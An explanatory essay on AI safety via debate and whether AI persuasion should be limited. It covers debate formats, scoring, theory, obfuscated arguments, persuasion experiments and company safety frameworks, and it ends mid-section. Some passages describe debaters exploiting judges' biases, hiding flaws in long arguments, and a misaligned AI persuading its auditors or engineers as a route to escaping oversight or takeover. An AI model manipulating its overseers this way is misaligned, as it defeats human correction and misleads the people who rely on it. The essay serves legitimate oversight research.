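# AI Debate as a Reason Not to Suppress Persuasive Argument

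## What is debate between AI systems, and what does persuasion mean in it?

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Developers then use the verdict to decide which answer to trust or which behaviour to reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. Debate requires models that argue well, which is a reason not to suppress persuasive ability in AI systems. The strength of that reason depends partly on what "persuasive" means.

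### Answers that people cannot check

One common way to train a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. This works only if the people scoring can tell good answers from bad ones. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, where a reader who does not understand the science has no good way to reward the more correct version. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that if annotators cannot separate true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

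*Scalable oversight* refers to methods by which a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable system. Asking the system to explain itself may not be enough. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that people may be unable to judge either a superhuman system's output or its justification for that output.

Irving and colleagues described tasks that are progressively harder for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge the result. For harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so a second system that points out flaws would help. But that system may also be mistaken, so someone has to point out its mistakes, and so on. Debate extends this process by having two equally capable systems attack each other's claims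 until a person knows enough to decide. It depends on their hypothesis that, in such a contest, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### One debate, turn by turn

Suppose a town wants to know whether an old bridge can carry its new 18-tonne buses. The correct answer is no, and it can be found in several hundred pages of engineering records. Two copies of an AI model have read the records, but the judge, a council officer with no engineering training, has not.

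1. **Question and answers.** The organisers put the question to both debaters and assign each an answer at random. Debater A must argue yes, Debater B no.
2. **Opening arguments.** Both write at the same time, neither seeing the other's text. A quotes a 2019 assessment that rates the bridge for 20 tonnes. B quotes a 2023 inspection that found corrosion in the bearings on which the deck rests.
3. **Rebuttals.** Each now reads the other's opening and replies. A produces a 2024 works order for new bearings, while B objects that the 20-tonne rating is older than the corrosion. In the last round B notes that the works order covers only the north end of the bridge, and that the inspectors found corrosion at both ends. A insists that no later document withdraws the rating.
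4. **Verdict.** The officer decides that "no" is 80% likely to be right.
5. **Reward.** If the debate is part of training, B's arguments earn a high reward and A's a low one.

Experimenters vary the debate format. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds, had the debaters write simultaneously in each, and limited each argument to 150 words. Software marked the quotations that appeared in the source text, and the judge was told to trust only those. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters were mostly people, had them write their opening arguments simultaneously and then take turns. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability after each round, and chose when to end the debate.

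Under their scoring rule, a debater's score is log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the judge finally puts on that debater's answer. If the judge ends at 80% for "no", B scores about −0.32 and A about −2.32. The judge's score is the same logarithm for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time she chose to continue. If "no" is correct and the officer continued twice, she scores about −0.42. A judge does best on average by reporting what she believes and stopping once another round would teach her too little to justify the penalty. Each debater does best by raising the judge's probability for the answer the coin toss assigned them, whether or not it is correct.

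That coin toss is a later addition. In the 2018 version, the agents state their own answers, which may agree. Assigning the answers makes experiments cleaner, but one debater always has to defend a false answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore also tested "open" debate, in which one model argues for the answer it prefers and its opponent takes the other side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, loosened the format further by having a proposer offer a solution that a critic may attack or agree with.

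AI researchers also use "debate" for a different practice, in which a group of models discusses a problem and then takes a majority vote, with no judge to persuade.

### The same question with a single adviser

Michael and colleagues removed the opponent to find out what it contributes to a debate. In this comparison, which they named *consultancy*, a single model (the consultant) argues for one assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge can question the consultant before deciding.

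Suppose the consultant in the bridge case is assigned to argue for "yes". It quotes the 20-tonne rating. The officer asks whether anything has happened to the bridge since 2019. The consultant replies that inspectors found some corroded bearings in 2023 and that the town ordered new ones the following year, and it quotes the works order. Every quotation is genuine. The officer would have to ask about the south end to catch the problem, but nothing has suggested to her that the two ends differ.

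Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge reads as much per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which one unreliable expert advises a person who cannot check its claims and hears from no one else. Some researchers think this comparison makes debate look better than it is. Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a probably weak baseline because the experimenters make the consultant defend a false answer half the time, which an ordinary model might not do. Researchers therefore also compare debate with "open consultancy", where the consultant picks its own answer, and, more simply, with a judge who answers without help from a stronger model.

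*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) observes that when someone asks a chatbot a question and decides whether to believe the reply, the exchange has the structure of consultancy. So if developers make a model more persuasive for debate and then release it as an assistant, it will do most of its persuading with no opponent.

### What the verdict is for

Developers can use debate to label answers. The judge marks a proposed answer right or wrong, and developers use the mark as data in place of an expert's opinion. Elasky and colleagues study this use of debate. The debaters' persuasive skill can stay inside the developer's own systems. The direct damage from a bad verdict is a wrong label, though training on that label can teach another model that a faulty answer was good.

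Debate can also be the training method itself. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to play two parts: "Alice" solves a mathematics problem and "Bob" criticises the solution. A weaker judge model, which the training never updates, votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25, before any penalties for length or format. A judge that never changes will keep making the same systematic errors. Training rewards any argument that triggers one of these errors, so such arguments become more common over many training steps. Winning through the judge's errors rather than by being right is usually called *judge hacking*.

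Irving and colleagues noted that nobody needs to hold a debate once training ends. The model simply gives its answer, and the hope is that training through debate has made that answer honest. Many experiments instead have already trained models debate, without training them further, and treat the judge's accuracy as a proxy for how useful the verdicts would be in training.

The remaining use of debate is advice, where a person with a decision to make reads both sides and makes up her own mind, as the officer does in the bridge example. Here the persuasion reaches her directly, and an error means she makes a bad decision, possibly with serious consequences.

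### What experimenters measure when they measure persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues wanted a measure of debating skill that would work even when nobody knows the right answers. They chose the win rate: how often the judge picks the debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they have the two debaters swap sides and take the average. A debater that wins more than half the time after the swap is the more persuasive of the pair. For a whole field of debaters they convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, where the expected win rate against an opponent is

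1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of the time.

This definition doesn't take into account whether the debater is defending the truth. Suppose two models face the same opponent. The first wins 90% of its debates when it has the true answer and 50% when it has the false one, while the second wins 70% either way. Both have a persuasiveness of 70%, but the first would help a judge a great deal and the second hardly at all. They differ in their *correct-side advantage*, the amount by which a debater is more persuasive when defending the truth, which is 40 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. Measuring this advantage requires knowing the right answers, so researchers test debate on questions that have already been settled.

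In self-play, copies of one model take both sides of the debate, so the model's win rate averaged over both sides is always one half. The judge's accuracy could still be anything, since it depends on how often the copy arguing for the true answer wins.

A win rate also doesn't show how a debater won. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told their debaters that winning was the primary objective and instructed them to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric". A debater can follow those instructions by finding the decisive document. It can also follow them by fixing an early impression in the judge's mind, writing at greater length, slipping in a fallacy, or using technical jargon, which are methods that Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) set out to test in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive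 Biases*. Either side of any question can use these methods, and a verdict won with them counts towards persuasiveness as much as one won with evidence.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers the most useful definitions for distinguishing these ways of winning. It defines persuasion as influence over a belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist, which separates it from coercion. *Rational persuasion* gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for herself. Deception, which means planting false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation. Exploiting someone's emotions can be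 another, even when it leaves her with no false belief.

These definitions concern the process of persuasion, and persuading someone with good reasons can still lead to a bad outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a person who is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child has an allergy. Similarly, a debater defending the false answer may offer accurate quotations and reasonable inferences, and the judge may decide wrongly because the other side missed a crucial fact.

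The boundary is also hard to find in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a fitness coach who cites real health benefits and shames the client in the same conversation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, lists the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no bright line. The bridge consultant, for example, quoted only genuine documents but left the officer believing that the town had dealt with the corrosion. Most people would call that misleading, though a checker that tested each sentence for truth would pass it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different arguments can support one correct verdict, so even a debater on the right side can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in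 what order, and can serve some other purpose while it wins.

After Michael's 2024 talk, an audience member asked roughly whether rewarding models for winning debates also rewards manipulation. Michael called the worry common and said that debate has to rely on the other debater to expose the trick, and on rules under which the judge credits only debaters who argue in good faith. This is a reasonable answer for debate, but it doesn't help chatbot users, who have no other debater.

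### The argument from debate

With the terms in place, the argument against suppressing persuasion runs as follows.

1. Debate is a valuable way to oversee AI systems whose answers people cannot check.
2. Debate needs persuasive models.
3. Suppressing persuasion would remove what debate needs.
4. Therefore developers should not suppress persuasion.

*Suppression* here means making a model less skilled at persuasion of every kind, or less willing to use it. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* lists this among possible responses, as "don't build anything too competent at persuasion", along with the more selective option of learning to tell systems that manipulate from systems that usefully inform. In *shaping*, developers train a model by rewarding some ways of persuading and penalising others, and the model keeps its ability to argue.

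Premise 1, the value of debate, is a hope that depends on several conditions. Buhl and colleagues are sympathetic to it, but they assume, among other things, that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough, and they do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument on this basis. The premise becomes doubtful if debate stops helping once the judge can see all the evidence, if it cannot correct a judge who starts with a wrong belief, if rhetoric regularly beats the truth, or if models trained to win learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

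To support Premise 2, the need for persuasive models, theory has to explain why *both* debaters must argue well, and experiments have to show that judges get closer to the truth as debaters get more persuasive.

Premise 3 depends on which abilities a limit would remove. A model that declines to lobby voters may still be able to argue about bridges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses keeping two versions of a model, one for general use that lacks a dangerous capability and one for vetted users that has it. A developer could in principle do the same with persuasion and keep the version skilled at debate for internal use.

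The conclusion can be challenged even if all three premises are true. Persuasive AI may do enough harm elsewhere to outweigh its use in oversight, so the reasons for wanting limits must be weighed too. The argument can also shift between two meanings of "persuasion". Debate may need models that are good at rational persuasion, while the people who want limits are mostly afraid of manipulation. Both sides can have what they want if training can remove manipulation and leave honest argument intact, but if the two turn out to be one skill, someone will have to choose between keeping it for debate and limiting it to prevent manipulation.

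## Why do some researchers want AI persuasion limited, and what would a limit remove?

Some researchers want limits partly because AI systems are already good at changing people's minds. Between October 2025 and May 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several universities ran four experiments that set leading AI models against skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that the models were more persuasive than every group of people they faced.

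### Champion debaters against chatbots

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a person or a model trying to persuade them, and then rated the stance again. The conversations usually lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. Persuasion here means the change in agreement compared with a control group that chatted with a model about something non-political.

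The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of whom were world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. One group of laypeople had qualified through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants.

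| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Of the participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A model raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

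The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Debaters who were coached, partly by practising against the AI that had beaten them, still trailed by about four points. But when the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and for both people and models, making more claims was associated with being more persuasive.

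Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

People may also be less inclined to argue with a machine. In the experiments in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), every participant talked to a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI objected less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, which would make arguing with it pointless. This is a reason to worry about persuasive chatbots, but also a reason to favor debate, where an opposing model makes the objections a person might not bother to make. Debate formats can also limit the volume of argument,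 as Khan and colleagues did with their 150-word arguments.

### From persuasion to takeover

The larger worry is about future systems, since shifting attitudes by a few points on a scale is far from catastrophic. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that AI systems are already within the human range at persuasion and could soon go well beyond it. In Linch's view, they would then have a key capability for many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. Linch's examples of "superhuman" are not hypnotic systems but ones substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy.

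Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the worry that persuasion could matter early, because an AI that cannot yet act in the world on its own could convince people to act for it. Tadepalli reproduces a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that superhuman persuasion would arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. An AI system would not always need to change anyone's opinion of what is right. One of Linch's examples is convincing people that all the other generals support a coup, which can become true because people believe it.

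Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could sway the people whose job is to audit it. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have every reason to trust a capable AI, unlike a reluctant customer dealing with a salesman. The question is then whether they will notice when some of what it tells them is off. In the bridge example, an officer who had followed the model's advice on a hundred earlier decisions, all of them sound, would have little reason to check the next one.

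Linch also sees dangers short of takeover. Persuasive systems could spread false beliefs just when people need good judgement about AI, or entrench preferences that people would have abandoned after better reflection. Barnes's 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion* described how such systems could pass on ideologies so faithfully that authoritarian rule becomes stable.

Barnes also explained why developers might build such systems without meaning to. To train a model to persuade, a developer can ask people whether it persuaded them. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. Training a model to explain things correctly is harder, because experts have to check the explanations. A developer that trains on customer feedback without such checks may end up with a model that tells people what they want to hear.

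Her essay lists four kinds of response:

- Keep highly persuasive AI systems rare, by not building them or by limiting the time people spend with them.
- Learn to distinguish systems that manipulate from systems that inform, and ban or label the manipulative ones.
- Build AI filters that people can use to screen out manipulative content.
- Give people other defences, such as ways to verify that they are talking to a human.

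Barnes thought the first would be hard because "everyone's so excited about building powerful AI", and preferred detection and filtering. But she also advised AI companies to prohibit persuasive uses of their products.

Neither writer treats the danger as certain. Barnes guessed that persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as more standard alignment failures. She gave a 15% chance that it would become feasible to build a system that half of people would come to trust above other sources, even after a warning that it might be lying, and that this would happen at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She called her numbers "very made-up". Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI fully automates AI research. Their case for limits rests more on how bad the outcome would be, and how little warning there might be, than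 on any demonstration that it is coming.

### The missing effects

If anyone can use an AI that persuades as well as the best humans, the effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli concluded that there is no evidence of AI persuasion "in the wild", even though every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, largely agrees. Industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work, far more slowly than software engineering has.

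Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, attributes this to the difficulty of getting people's attention. Experimenters pay their participants to sit and talk, but a campaign cannot count on voters to do the same. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign but not revolutionary.

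The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

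At least one troubling result comes from outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. According to Linch, the AI accounts did better than about 98% of users, and some posed as people such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had come to be argued with, which removes part of the attention problem. Still, the case shows how much more a model may achieve when nobody holds it to the rules of an ethical experiment.

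The effects of a single conversation may also be a poor guide to those of a long relationship with an AI. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) describes UK AI Security Institute research which found that some people increasingly seek AI companionship while enjoying it less. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make a persuasive effect last.

The absence of these effects is strong evidence against any claim that chatbots are already transforming elections. It is weaker evidence against Linch's takeover argument, because a system trying to escape oversight wouldn't need to reach millions of distracted voters. It could try to persuade a few engineers, auditors or officials who already read its output all day. The judge in a debate belongs to this group because her job is to pay attention to persuasive AI.

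### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do if a model acquires them. The companies disagree about whether persuasion should be on the list.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* included persuasion as a risk category. The category's top threshold, quoted in the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. The revised framework focuses on "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet its criteria. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour,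 restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The commentary argued that the company's reasoning was unconvincing and that persuasion should remain at least a subject for research. At the time, comparable frameworks at other companies had no persuasion category either. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set its thresholds around weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research.

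Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps this level and places it under misuse, beside cyberattacks and weapons. Linch's central fear, that an AI system might manipulate people for its own ends, would fit more naturally under misalignment, which the framework handles in a separate section.

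A model that reaches a critical capability level can keep the capability. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the level as the point where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The safeguards in the misuse section concern security and deployment. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the manipulation level exploratory. Its researchers measure efficacy (how well a model's manipulation works) and propensity (how often the model attempts it).

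### Four kinds of limit, and what each would cost a debater

A limit can reduce a model's willingness to persuade, reduce its skill at persuading, or leave the model unchanged and restrict who can use it. People call all three "limiting persuasion", but they affect debate very differently.

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, such as writing propaganda for a political campaign. The model keeps its persuasive skill, so a debate about a bridge could go ahead as before. But if the model also refuses to argue for claims it considers false or dangerous, Debater A, assigned to say that a corroded bridge is safe, might decline or make only a feeble effort, and the officer would lose one side of the debate. Experimenters can measure how often models do this, and a developer could exempt its own debates from the rule.

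**Not training for persuasion** means that the developer never rewards a model for changing someone's mind. Taken strictly, this would rule out debate as a training method. Developers could still stage debates between models trained for other purposes and use the verdicts to label answers.

This limit would make models somewhat less persuasive. In an earlier project, the UK AI Security Institute tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people. By Simon's account, training models to persuade made more difference than their size, and it also tended to make them less accurate. Yet the limit might leave most of the danger in place, because the models that beat the champion debaters were general-purpose ones that Hackenburg and colleagues had only prompted to argue with facts and evidence.

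Training a model to be less persuasive is the limit that would hurt a debater most. Debater B wins the bridge case by noticing that the works order covers only the north end and getting the officer to see why that matters. A developer probably couldn't make B worse at convincing people in general without also making it worse at this. If models persuade largely by producing relevant claims, a model trained to be unpersuasive may produce fewer of them and leave out the one that would have settled the question.

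One proposal tries to avoid this drawback by making AI good at being correct but bad at persuading people of falsehoods. Its proponent fears that even a well-meaning AI could talk humanity into a terrible mistake in moral philosophy, where nobody has a clear way to check the answer. The proposed method penalises the model whenever raters approve of a provably wrong answer, in the hope that it becomes worse at defending false answers on every subject. The model might instead learn to be unconvincing only where someone can catch its errors, or just pretend to be unconvincing. The proponent doubts that this particular method would work.

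If such a method did work, it would help debate by giving debaters a large correct-side advantage. But a model can only favour what it *believes* is correct. If both copies wrongly believed the bridge was sound, the one assigned to argue "no" would be unpersuasive, and the officer would be worse off than with two ordinary advocates.

A developer might also try to remove only manipulation. That would satisfy people who mainly fear deception, but it would not address every worry about power. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that an AI could be superhumanly persuasive by entirely rational means. It would look for actions that benefit both the person it is persuading and itself (or whoever deployed it), then present true evidence of the benefit. A system could gain a great deal of influence this way without misleading anyone.

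The last option is **restricting access**, so that only the company or vetted users can use a persuasive model. This would not affect the developer's own debates, but the town council could no longer hold one unless it was an approved user.

Restricting access would concentrate persuasive power in a few hands. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists exclusive access to superhuman persuasion among the capabilities that senior people in an AI project or a government could use to build up power before a coup. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even when everyone has equal access, suppliers can tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Restricting access also would not protect the developer's own staff. A misaligned system would have most reason to persuade its engineers, auditors and debate judges, who would still be working with its most persuasive version, and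 fewer outsiders could notice if it was misleading the staff.

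## Why does the theory of debate need both sides to argue well?

The harm that a limit on persuasion would do to debate depends on which skills debaters need. Since 2018, theorists have modeled debate as a mathematical game and studied when the debater with the true answer can guarantee a win. Their proofs require narrower skills than the persuasiveness that experimenters measure, and in some recent proofs one debater needs surprisingly little skill.

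### A game with one winner

Irving and colleagues made debate a zero-sum game, where one debater's gain is always the other's loss, so neither can benefit from letting the other's mistake pass. They also considered rewarding both debaters for being honest together. However, nobody has a definition of honesty to build into such a reward, so two AI systems could get the reward by agreeing on the same lie.

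The first example in "AI Safety via Debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, and nothing about the beaches in Bali or the summers in Alaska. She can learn something about the whole question from it only because each debater chose the best reply available. If Bob had not known about the expedited service, she would have rejected Bali for a bad reason.

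Irving and colleagues hoped that training would bring the debaters to an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy, and that both would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They also warned that the debaters need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Self-play solves part of this problem by matching the two in strength.

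### Narrowing a long count to one number

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 1,024. The right answer is 172. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but she has no time to test a thousand.

Irving and colleagues described a debate that settles this kind of question. Alice states a total, then gives a separate count for each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. Alice splits that half in two, Bob chooses again, and they continue until one number is left.

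Say Alice claims 173, having counted 943 as a prime. A competent Bob follows the error down:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 513–1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 769–1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 897–1,024 | 19 | 18 |
| 897–960 | 9 | 8 |
| 929–960 | 6 | 5 |
| 929–944 | 4 | 3 |
| 937–944 | 3 | 2 |
| 941–944 | 2 | 1 |
| 943–944 | 1 | 0 |
| 943 | 1 | 0 |

The judge tests 943, finds that it is 23 × 41, and Bob wins after making ten choices. Doubling the range adds only one more choice, so a range of about a trillion numbers would take forty.

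A weaker Bob might be sure that 173 is wrong but unable to count well enough to tell which half contains the mistake. As soon as he picks a half that Alice counted correctly, she can tell the truth for the rest of the debate. The judge tests a number, finds that Alice was right about it, and declares her the winner. If Bob guesses every time, he will reach 943 in one debate out of 1,024. If he chooses correctly 90% of the time, he still wins only about 35% of debates, because there are ten splits and 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. At 99% he wins about 90%.

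An honest Alice needs the same skill. If she correctly answers 172 but puts one prime in the wrong half, a dishonest Bob can pursue that mistake and win.

Strictly speaking, only the honest debater has to argue well for the verdict to be right. But developers hold debates because they don't know which side is right, so they can't make only the honest side skilled. The essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this with Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office. Moses drafted laws containing a few key phrases that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them did not notice. If an AI system drafted laws, an opponent would need to know the law equally well to check it.

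### How much a limited judge could decide

The prime count is one case of a general result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, *H*, that runs in *polynomial time*, which means the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The questions *H* can decide depend on the help it gets.

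- With no help, *H* reads the question *q* and answers it. It can decide the problems in the class called P.
- With one adviser, who offers a solution *x*, it can decide the problems in NP, where the answer is yes if some *x* exists that passes the check *H*(*q*, *x*).
- With two debaters who speak once each, the answer is yes if Alice has a statement *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) holds for every reply *y* that Bob could make.
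- When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, *H* can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The opponent has to be good because Alice's statement is sound only if it holds "for every reply," and the judge sees just one. The judge can treat that reply as standing for all the others only if Bob would have found a winning reply had there been one.

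The problems in PSPACE include playing any game of limited length perfectly and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps. Irving and colleagues did not expect real systems to solve problems this hard, and called the result an analogy. Their proof assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power, which no AI system will have.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

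In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how people debated physics problems under these rules. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers found rules to counter most of them. They found no rule against the *obfuscated argument*, a long case for a false conclusion with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

Such an argument is easy to build. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. She picks another claim, A, that neither side can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true. She then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but no one knows which. She can defend each assertion the same way, with a new uncertain claim each time. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 steps, of which exactly one is false.

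The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. The judge will struggle to tell the two arguments apart by checking steps, because almost every step in the flawed one is correct too. To have an even chance of finding one bad step among 1,024, she would have to check half of them. Barnes and Christiano noted that in some of the honest physics arguments, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident about an individual step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

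A computer can quickly show that a very large number has factors, even when it can't feasibly find them. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factor below some point and none above it. Her opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to distrust this argument, but they could see no similar warning sign in the physics arguments.

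This problem is worse than Bob's weakness in the prime count example, because a debater can know the right answer and still lose to an equally skilled opponent. Barnes and Christiano observed that experts are often right to be 90% confident of something without being able to write out a case that a layperson could check step by step. The experts' confidence may come from having seen hundreds of similar problems. When the researchers assumed that debaters had realistic computing power, they concluded that debate could be trusted only for conclusions the honest debater has the resources to verify.

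### Writing the whole argument out

One way to stop a debater from hiding a flaw is to make her write out every step of her reasoning. Her opponent then points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this works under certain assumptions.

If the full calculation takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more, on the order of *T* log *T*, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the calculation is. An honest Bob no longer has to be as strong as Alice, because he can find the flaw by going through the written steps.

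In the bridge example, Debater A would have to include a line saying that the works order covers all the corroded bearings, and Debater B could point to that line.

The 2023 paper also covers cases where people disagree about whether a step is right. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because its methods are clearly flawed. She must predict how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If Bob challenges her, the organisers ask human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. This works only if small errors in such predictions do not add up to a large error in the conclusion. The number of human judgements needed rises with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to them.

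The guarantee holds only if the debaters can do two difficult things. They must accurately predict what people would say about any step, and they must write out an argument that a patient person could check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the second condition may fail. A model may have learned shortcuts from an enormous amount of data, and a version of its reasoning that a human could follow might be too long for it to write. Spelling out only the parts that the opponent challenges would shorten the argument, but it would also bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Alice could again make claims that neither side can check.

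### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the *prover*, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, now gives a probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error.

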